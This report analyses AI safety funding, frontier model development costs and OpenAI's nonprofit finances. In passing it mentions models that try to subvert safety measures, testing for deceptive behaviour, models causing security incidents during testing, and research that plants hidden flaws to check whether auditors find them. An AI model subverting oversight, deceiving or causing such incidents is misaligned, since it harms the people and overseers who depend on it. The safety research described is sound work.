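# How funding shapes which AI safety and governance institutions get built

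## AI safety institutions and the money they run on

AI safety institutions are organisations that try to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. They began as a few charities and university centres. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all the work and spent $1.75 million between them, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Two years later more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. Governments have since joined, as have companies that spend billions of dollars a year.

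Six kinds of institution make up the field. Research nonprofits study how AI systems go wrong and how people might keep control of them. Redwood Research, for instance, designs safety measures meant to work even when a model tries to subvert them. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test other organisations' models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. Policy institutes work on laws, standards and strategy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, for example, compiles data on AI investment and computer chips for officials and researchers. Grantmakers choose which groups to fund. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Governments run their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute,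 which tests the most powerful models before their release. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day and also employ safety researchers.

The boundaries between types of institution are loose. BlueDot Impact started in 2022 as a training organisation, and by November 2026 it had also given away $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of the field's donors.

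### What the providers of money expect in return

Nonprofits get most of their money from grants. Recipients don't repay grants and donors get no ownership, but donors attach purposes, end dates and sometimes rules. General support grants have the fewest restrictions, and recipients may spend them on anything within their mission. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a general support grant of $25.6 million for three years. The Foresight Institute's 2026 call for AI projects was stricter, capping overhead at 10 per cent and requiring recipients to make all the work open source. Donors may also object to what a recipient says in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, withdrew a grant recommendation for this reason. Manifund reports that the funders would not pay the rest of the grant.

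Equity investors buy shares in a company and expect them to gain value. They usually get votes too, though founders can negotiate this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake that can elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Business partners hold mainly non-voting shares.

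Those partners have other ways to influence Anthropic. Leo Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each an investor, customer, cloud provider, distributor and competitor of Anthropic. A shareholder with no vote can still have a lot of influence if it also supplies the compute, the computing power the company uses to train and run its models. Customers need not care about a company's mission, but they want a useful product now and can leave. Two customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and many of the largest have no long-term contract.

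Public funding comes through ministers and parliaments, and the recipient has to fit the government's plans. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then planned a flat £60 million a year until 2029/30. Few charities know their funding that far ahead, but the flat amount is not adjusted for inflation, let alone for growth in the industry the institute tests.

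Companies also donate compute. The chipmaker Nvidia committed five years of computing capacity, which it valued at $250 million, to British research on the safety of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million of model credits to a British government programme against biological threats, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Recipients can spend these credits only on the donor's models, so they still need cash for salaries and rent. The credits' stated value also depends on prices the donor sets.

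A single project can draw on several of these sources. Companies, foundations and public bodies back the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its supporters include OpenAI, Microsoft, and Canadian and Australian public research bodies, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

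### From $100,000 to $10 billion a year

The institutions differ in size by a factor of about 100,000. The smallest, the Corrigibility Research Fund, supports work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. In its first round, it made eight awards totalling $132,000 from more than 100 applications, and it has also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. The next smallest in 2025 was the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund that mostly backed individuals and small projects.

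FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is funded at around $10 million a year. It announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it would grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers within a year. Most of the $30 million is a three-year, $28.675 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Longterm Wiki, 2026), or about $9.6 million a year.

The AI Security Institute's budget of £66 million is roughly $88 million at late-2026 exchange rates. DSIT reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity, so its budget understates its resources. The billion-dollar step comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026.

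| Yearly scale | Institution and sum | What the sum buys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Corrigibility Research Fund: $207,000 in grants and prizes in 2026, to 1 November | Short stretches of individual researchers' time, at about $16,500 per grant | Manifund |
| $1 million | Long-Term Future Fund: $1.2 million in 2025 | 20 grants, mostly between $10,000 and $150,000 | Manifund |
| $10 million | FAR.AI: about $9.6 million a year from its largest grant | Salaries for a growing research team | Longterm Wiki |
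| $100 million | UK AI Security Institute: £66 million in 2025/26 | More than 100 technical staff and a standing programme of model tests | DSIT |
| $1 billion | Coefficient Giving: over $1 billion of AI safety commitments expected in 2026 | Other institutions' salaries and compute, often for years ahead | Coefficient Giving |
| $10 billion | Anthropic: $12.65 billion of operating expenses in 2025 | Compute and infrastructure ($7.33 billion), then staff and everything else | Almazora |

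Funding pays for different things at different scales. A small grant lets someone work on a problem for a few months without another job. Mid-sized funding pays salaries and, if it runs for several years, gives people enough security to accept posts. In the largest organisations, chips and data centres are the main expense, and at Anthropic they made up 58 per cent of operating expenses. On the 2025 figures, Anthropic spent as much as the AI Security Institute's yearly budget about every two and a half days.

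The billion-dollar row needs careful reading because it counts commitments, which are spent later. Coefficient Giving's 2026 total includes more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that is unlikely to spend that much by December.

### How much the whole field receives

No single series runs from 2014 to 2026. Different people made the estimates below, for different purposes, and the gaps are real.

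| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of organisations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same, plus a rough allowance for safety researchers inside companies |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same as for 2015 |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | A forecast on the same basis |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by the effective altruism movement, as estimated by the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
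| 2020 | $10–50 million | The philosopher Toby Ord's range for spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2022 | About $73 million | AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy alone |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same as for 2024 |
| 2025 | About $566 million | The sum of the main donors that Manifund lists |
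| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's expected commitments, on its 2024 definition |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | The sum of what Manifund expects its listed donors to give |

Existential risk here means risk to humanity's survival or its long-term future. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than existential risk. It counted each company researcher as $300,000 a year, a loose guess, so its totals include more than philanthropy. The 2017 forecast was "a very loose guess", in its author's words, and later writers often give about $9 million instead.

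Estimates for recent years depend just as much on definitions. Coefficient Giving's contribution for 2025 is $324 million according to the public grant list of its main AI fund, $351 million according to its own statement about technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and $409 million according to Manifund's sum of two public lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. The figures for 2024 differ even more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what AI safety and security received from philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI, well above the $168 million that the largest donor committed under its narrower headings. Coefficient Giving gave no breakdown for the comparison.

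Regranting, in which one grantmaker funds another, can lead to double counting. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy funds the grants that FAR.AI makes, so adding up both organisations' grants counts that money twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled donor fund, made $2.77 million of the $7.05 million in grants on Manifund's platform in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund warns of double counting but judges that it does not change the overall picture. That seems right, because the grantmakers that mostly pass on other people's money are small compared with Coefficient Giving.

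The larger uncertainty about 2026 is how much the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, will give to AI safety. Thalia Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that it had pledged $1 billion of grants within a year across all its causes. Manifund guesses that $250 million will go to AI safety, but as of 1 November the foundation had not published its list of grantees in that area. Without that $250 million, the expected total drops to about $1.6 billion. It is therefore safe to say that commitments for 2026 exceed $1 billion, but not to give a more exact figure.

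### Resource dependence, and two versions of the thesis

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's theory of resource dependence, set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), holds that organisations adapt to whoever controls the resources they cannot do without, such as money. The controller has more influence when the resource is more important, when the controller is freer to withhold it, and when there are fewer other suppliers. A dependent organisation can comply, look for more suppliers, build up reserves, or learn to produce the resource itself.

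AI safety institutions do several of these things. Anthropic is moving from rented cloud services towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. Coefficient Giving found that many of the strongest nonprofits want only a minority of their income to come from any one donor. A group that accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, can take at most one dollar from it for each dollar it raises elsewhere, so each outside dollar it fails to raise reduces its budget by two dollars.

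For policy groups, who gives the money matters as well as how much they give. Coefficient Giving, the dominant donor, observed that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy from European ones. It was appealing for new donors at the time, so it had reason to stress how useful they would be. But its view still deserves some weight, because it was also admitting that its own money suits some recipients badly.

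The claim that funding shapes AI safety institutions has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that money determines how large they get and how long they last. For example, Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year funding renewal of $68 million, more than twice what it had received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years. Few people would dispute the weak form as a general tendency, though it can have exceptions.

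The strong form of the claim is that money decides which kinds of institution can exist and what they may say. Good Ventures will not fund some conservative policy groups, which may never open unless another donor appears. The company that runs SFF's grant rounds does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, so speaking in certain ways could lose an organization funding.

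Evidence about the largest institutions is more ambiguous. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger because the company wants to sound normal to investors. But prospectuses are full of standard legal language, so the wording may not reflect investor pressure. In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing the share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay urging the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. The company released a new model that same month. If investors' money constrained Anthropic in this case, it affected the company's actions more than its chief executive's public statements.

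### Rival explanations

A lack of money may not have limited a given institution's growth. If it did, the institution should hire and expand soon after a grant arrives, and shrink when the grant ends. If something else was scarce, the money should go unspent.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures that year but lacked the staff to place it. He said that having one fewer grantmaker would usually mean that millions stayed in an account for another year. A commenter who had evaluated applications for SFF was puzzled by this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some groups were waiting for staff to review them, while others fell below the bar for further funding or were holding out for money from different donors.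 Only the first group is held up by a shortage of staff. Those holding out for other donors lack money from the sources they want, which is another example of resource dependence.

Ideas for new AI safety projects, and founders to carry them out, may be scarce. Coefficient Giving's staff say in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see, such as policy work in neglected countries and better security software for AI companies.

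Administrative obstacles can stop a project that has both money and people. University bureaucracies held up early safety grants for months. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7 million still to give away, and its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy.

Finally, political decisions can provide sums that no funding application would. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing, the British government promised the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million. That equals two years of the budget DSIT had planned for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the wider package as a way to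 help British AI firms grow and keep the country safe.

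## What it costs to develop a frontier AI model

Developing a frontier model takes specialised chips, the equipment that connects them, electricity, staff and data. Developers first run many experiments to work out how to build the model. They then start a final training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months until it predicts its training data well. Published cost figures often cover only the final run, which is a small part of the total.

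### Where the money goes

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the cost of the final training runs for leading models released up to the end of 2023. On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of hardware and energy, other server components 29 per cent, networking between servers 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments, of four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff, including their pay in company shares, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of that cost, hardware for 47 to 64 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. The staff figures are rough because they rely on lists of contributors and guesses about how much time each person spent. Still, staff and hardware clearly grew together. GPT-3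 had 25 listed contributors and used up about $4 million of hardware over its development, while GPT-4 had 284 and used up about $90 million.

These totals leave out data-centre buildings and the cost of acquiring data, so they are too low. Some data costs are now part of the computing bill, though, because developers use existing models to generate training material for new ones.

### One run, and the chips it needs

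The basic formula for the hardware cost of a run is:

amortised hardware cost = hardware price × (length of run ÷ useful life)

Adding energy and staff gives the cost of the whole run.

Suppose a developer installs 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, and expects them to last four years. The hardware costs $4 billion. A 100-day training run uses 100 of the chips' 1,460 days, or about $274 million of the hardware cost. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, energy adds about $29 million. Five hundred researchers and engineers working for a year at $330,000 each, the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, add $165 million. The total is about $468 million.

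The hardware cost depends on how fast chips lose value. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value in a year, because newer chips do more work for the same price. Under their formula, the hardware for the same run would cost about $353 million if the run started as soon as the chips came out.

The developer needs $4 billion worth of chips however it accounts for wear, and this expense keeps small institutions out. The figure is probably low. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. At that rate, the 150 megawatts in the example would cost $5.7 billion.

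With a smaller cluster of 10,000 chips, the developer would need only $400 million up front, and the run would still use up $274 million of hardware. But it would take 1,000 days, and the model would come out about two and a half years later than a rival's.

A developer that buys the full cluster also has to find a use for it after the training run, because the chips still have 93 per cent of their life left. A company can use them to serve customers or train its next model, but a charity with one research project has no customers, and its chips lose value even when idle.

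Renting chips avoids the cost of buying them and might make a single run affordable. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed rents of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour for two Chinese developers. At those prices, the 240 million chip-hours in the example would cost $360 million to $720 million. Coefficient Giving could pay for one such run if it gave up a large part of its other grants for 2026.

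But large clusters are hard to get for only 100 days. Anthropic told investors that compute on short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute on its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Those deals last up to 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To sign a contract that long, a developer needs revenue or investors that the chips' owner trusts. OpenAI's founders faced a smaller version of this problem when they relied on donations.

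### How costs have grown, and the share that goes on experiments

Cottier and colleagues measured the trend in two ways. They counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten that had used the most compute at the time of its release, which gave them 41 models. For each, they estimated the cost of the energy and the hardware used up. Where the data allowed, they also multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices. The rental method gave costs about twice as high on average, but the growth rates were similar: costs had risen by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 by the first method and 2.5 by the second. Uncertainty about the cost of any one model therefore matters less for the trend.

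The most expensive training run in the study's data was GPT-4's, at $40 million. Buying the hardware for that run cost about $800 million, 20 times as much. Extending the trend, the study projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that someone would spend close to that much on a single run that year.

Amodei's prediction looks too high, at least for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of all the models it later released, including GPT-4.5. It spent about $5 billion in total on research and development compute. The other 90 per cent went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

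Denain and Wu checked whether other companies had a similar split. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research computing costs when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how many calculations each company's final training runs needed, how fast the chips realistically worked and what they cost to rent.

| Developer | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
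|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. But final runs account for a minority of spending at all three companies, and only very large errors would change that.

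Cottier and colleagues assumed that the whole development process used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about ten, although its total includes basic research that may serve many later models. At that ratio, the $274 million run in the example would be part of a research programme costing about $2.7 billion. A donor who paid only for the final run would have to rely on other people's research to decide what to train.

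The final training run has become a poor guide to whether development costs are rising. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but thought GPT-5 had probably taken more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025.

### What the companies spend now

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. This spending covers both developing models and answering customers' requests. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, which together come close to the total that the prospectus later gave.

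Customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, Nolan reported. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute took 58 per cent of revenue, up from a little under half in the second quarter. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it.

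That money has helped Anthropic commit to spending about $895.4 billion in the coming years, mostly on compute and infrastructure. This includes up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX through 2029 and $125.2 billion in rent on five-year leases for dedicated data centres. Suppliers also help with the financing. Forlini reported that Broadcom, a chip supplier, may provide up to $42 billion. The planned share sale would raise another $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, at the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would cover about a year and a half of computing at the third quarter's rate.

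OpenAI depends much more on investors. In 2025 it spent $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its loss was larger than the gap between those figures, at about $38.5 billion according to audited accounts (Zitron 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The company expects its spending to exceed the cash it takes in by $45 billion in 2026 and by another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*). Its latest reported quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

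The two Chinese developers spend far less.

| Developer and period | Compute | All operating spending | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | About $9.9 billion | $17.5 billion | $17 billion | Nolan; Dina |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17 billion | $34 billion | $13 billion | Stan; Epoch AI |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $180 million | $314 million | $53 million | Epoch AI |
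| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $192 million | $312 million | $27 million | Epoch AI |

Much of the hardware belongs to the large technology companies. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Together, that is up to $740 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by these companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings for any further growth.

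Most of this money does not pay for frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the spending affects the compute available to everyone else, because data centre owners also want chips for their own products. Anthropic warned investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and that its suppliers might put their own needs first.

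Money may not be the tightest limit for the richest labs. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But Anthropic has $17 billion of quarterly revenue, and a nonprofit that wanted to train a frontier model would run out of money long before a shortage of chips limited it.

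### Whether poorer institutions can catch up

One objection is that any given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper to achieve. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by about 38 per cent a year. Developers also find more efficient methods, and some release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI judged in a review of its 2025 findings that new frontier abilities would probably be widely available in less than a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer.

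Cheaper chips have not lowered the cost of developing frontier models, because the leading labs buy many more chips. Final training runs became 2.4 times as expensive each year while chips were improving.

Staying a little behind the frontier costs much less. A follower can read published research, copy proven methods, and train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for this purpose. If followers can skip most of the experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, which fits that prediction, but 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent. Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive.

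Clever methods can also partly make up for a lack of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which developed efficient techniques while short of chips. Scarcity can push a lab to try risky ideas that a richer one would avoid on a very expensive training run. But a richer lab can test many more ideas at large scale, which matters because some methods that work in small models fail in big ones.

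Even developers behind the frontier spend far more than AI safety charities. MiniMax spent $314 million in nine months, more than 30 times the annual value of FAR.AI's largest grant. Coefficient Giving could afford to fund a developer of that size, but the developer's model would trail the frontier and rely on other companies' discoveries.

Institutions that only want to study AI models can avoid the cost of training one by downloading an open-weight model. However, they then depend on companies continuing to publish such models, and they can't use these models to examine a new frontier system before its release.

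### Which safety research needs frontier-scale compute

Policy analysis and mathematical theory need hardly any compute, and many experiments need only a little. For example, researchers can trace how a small model stores and uses information, or train a hidden flaw into an open-weight model and test whether auditors find it. They can also pay for access to a company's model and check whether a monitoring system catches the model's mistakes. At the rental prices above, running eight chips all year costs between $105,000 and $210,000, which a university group with a modest grant can afford.

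Larger experiments strain a nonprofit's budget. Renting a thousand chips for 30 days would cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million. If FAR.AI paid no salaries and spent the whole $9.6 million a year from its largest grant on chips, it could rent about 365 to 730 year-round, less than 1 per cent of the cluster in the worked example. Groups of this size can retrain or modify existing models but can't develop one that competes with the best.

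Research on the training process itself is the hardest to do outside a frontier lab. Small experiments can show whether it is promising to remove dangerous material from the training data, for example, or to change how a developer rewards a model for good behaviour. Testing either change directly at the frontier would require training a very large model with the change and preferably another without it. In the example, that one comparison would use up $548 million of hardware. Even rich labs have reason to run most such tests on smaller models and extrapolate. But they can also try a method on a large run they already planned to pay for, which outsiders can't do without their cooperation.

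Testing a finished frontier model is far cheaper than training it. Evaluators mainly need skilled staff and enough compute to run the model many times. They also need the developer's permission to test the model before release or examine its internal workings. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has public money and computers, relies on companies for access to their unreleased models. More funding would let it run more tests, but would not by itself get it access to a model that a company wanted to keep private.

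## Why donations could not pay for OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave it about $130 million over the next four years. In March 2019 its leaders set up a company that could take investors' money, saying they had been unable to raise enough as a nonprofit. If they were right, donations alone cannot pay for building frontier AI.

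### What a nonprofit cannot sell

American nonprofits operate under a nondistribution constraint, which lets them pay reasonable wages and fees but bars them from paying profits to the people who control them. *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* (Fisman and Hubbard 2003) treats this rule as the defining feature of nonprofits. The rule helps nonprofits raise money, because donors can rarely check how a charity uses their gifts and are more willing to give if nobody can pocket the surplus.

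The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that the same rule leaves nonprofits short of capital. A nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares in its future profits, as a company can. It can borrow, but lenders gain nothing extra if a risky project succeeds and may lose everything if it fails, so they want the borrower to have collateral or a steady income. The nonprofit's other sources of money are gifts and whatever surplus it earns. If its costs suddenly jump, it may be unable to cover them, however valuable its work is.

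OpenAI's accounts fit this argument well. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, the nonprofit earned nothing from selling services from 2016 to 2024. It had surpluses of $2.6 million in 2016 and $4.6 million in 2017, then a deficit of $1.6 million in 2018.

OpenAI also had little collateral to offer a lender. At the end of 2018 its property and equipment were worth $1.6 million, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, and it had spent $51.5 million that year, mostly on rented computers and salaries, which a lender cannot repossess. Its only loans at the start of 2018 were $3 million from its own officers or directors. These were probably part of the $3.75 million that Altman lent OpenAI and later forgave, as reported in TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy*.

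OpenAI had no shares to offer, which also made hiring harder. *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of messages released by OpenAI and through a court case, shows how the founders tried to make up for this. In February 2016 the standard offer to a new researcher was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Researchers could take the bonus as shares in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran, or in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares.

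OpenAI sometimes paid high salaries in cash. Sutskever, its research director, received $1.9 million in 2016, about 17 per cent of its spending that year. But OpenAI could not do this for everyone. In January 2018 Brockman, the chief technology officer, told Musk that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI lost people.

### A billion dollars pledged, $130 million received

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and told them to announce $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote in November 2015. Other backers of the pledge included the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon, and the Indian technology company Infosys. YC Research, a nonprofit linked to Y Combinator, also joined the pledge, but TechStory reports that it never gave anything.

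The tax filings show how much arrived.

| Year | Donations | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |
| Total | $130.5 million | $94.8 million |

Expenses fell in 2019 because the new company took over most of the staff and work. Donations therefore paid for the laboratory for a little over three years.

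Even the rise in 2018 is misleading, because the tax filing for that year includes $20 million that a donor had promised in 2017 but paid in 2018. Without that gift, OpenAI would have brought in $30 million, well short of its expenses, which had grown by 80 per cent in a year.

A few donors gave most of the money. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) puts Musk's gifts at less than $45 million and everyone else's at more than $90 million. In November 2017, Musk complained that he had supplied 70 per cent of the cash when he had expected to be one donor among several. That would be roughly $33 million of the $47 million received by the end of that year. If Open Philanthropy had by then paid the first $10 million of the grant described below, all the other donors together had given about $4 million.

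As OpenAI grew, its main expense changed from staff to computing. Salaries made up 59 per cent of its spending in 2016. In 2018, cloud computing accounted for 59 per cent ($30.6 million), and pay and benefits for 30 per cent.

Donated computing power came with problems. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of cloud computing over three years for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI try Microsoft's software and promote its cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him nauseous. Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement within days, but the revised terms let either side end the deal at any time, even though Altman's team had wanted a formal agreement so that it could count on having the computers.

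### Open Philanthropy's $30 million and a seat on the board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. The annual amount nearly matched the $10.5 million forecast for the whole AI safety field that year. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy justified the grant by the partnership that came with it. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

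OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement because it thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. It also liked that OpenAI had other donors, and warned that paying for most of an organisation's work can make it answer mainly to one funder.

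Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a reason to discount its favourable view of OpenAI's leaders, though they also gave it unusually good information about the lab.

The seat gave Karnofsky a direct say in how OpenAI was run. *OpenAI supporters* (OpenAI, 2018) lists him as one of four directors when Musk left in February 2018. A year later, he was one of eight. Open Philanthropy owned no shares, so its influence depended on the board keeping him and on any hope of further grants, whereas an investor would have kept its voting rights for as long as it held its shares. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, but his seat did not stop OpenAI's change to a for-profit company, an idea he had reportedly disliked when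 the founders first discussed it.

### How the estimate grew to billions

At first the founders did not think a lack of computing power was their main problem. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that large clusters of chips helped but mattered less than excellent researchers.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, and he estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. Researchers had previously used large clusters mainly to run many experiments at once, so a university with fewer chips could still run any single experiment that Google could. New methods then let hundreds of chips work on one experiment, which could be 100 times larger and still finish in about the same time. OpenAI was already using thousands of processor cores for a single experiment on the video game Dota 2.

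Sutskever's first request, in July, was to expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, to 5,000. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the estimated cost as at most $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Donors could have paid that. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, and he thought the total needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would be less than $10 billion.

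Other estimates from the following 18 months varied widely, partly because they covered different things.

| What the money was for | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Donations received in 2018, the best year | $49.9 million | ProPublica |
| OpenAI's needs for 2018, at most (Brockman, November 2017) | $150 million | OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) |
| First fundraising round for a company (discussed in August 2017) | $200 million to $1 billion | *OpenAI email archives* |
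| Running Google's laboratory DeepMind in 2016, without compute | About $250 million | *OpenAI email archives* |
| OpenAI's starting budget as part of Tesla (Musk's proposal) | $1 billion | OpenAI |
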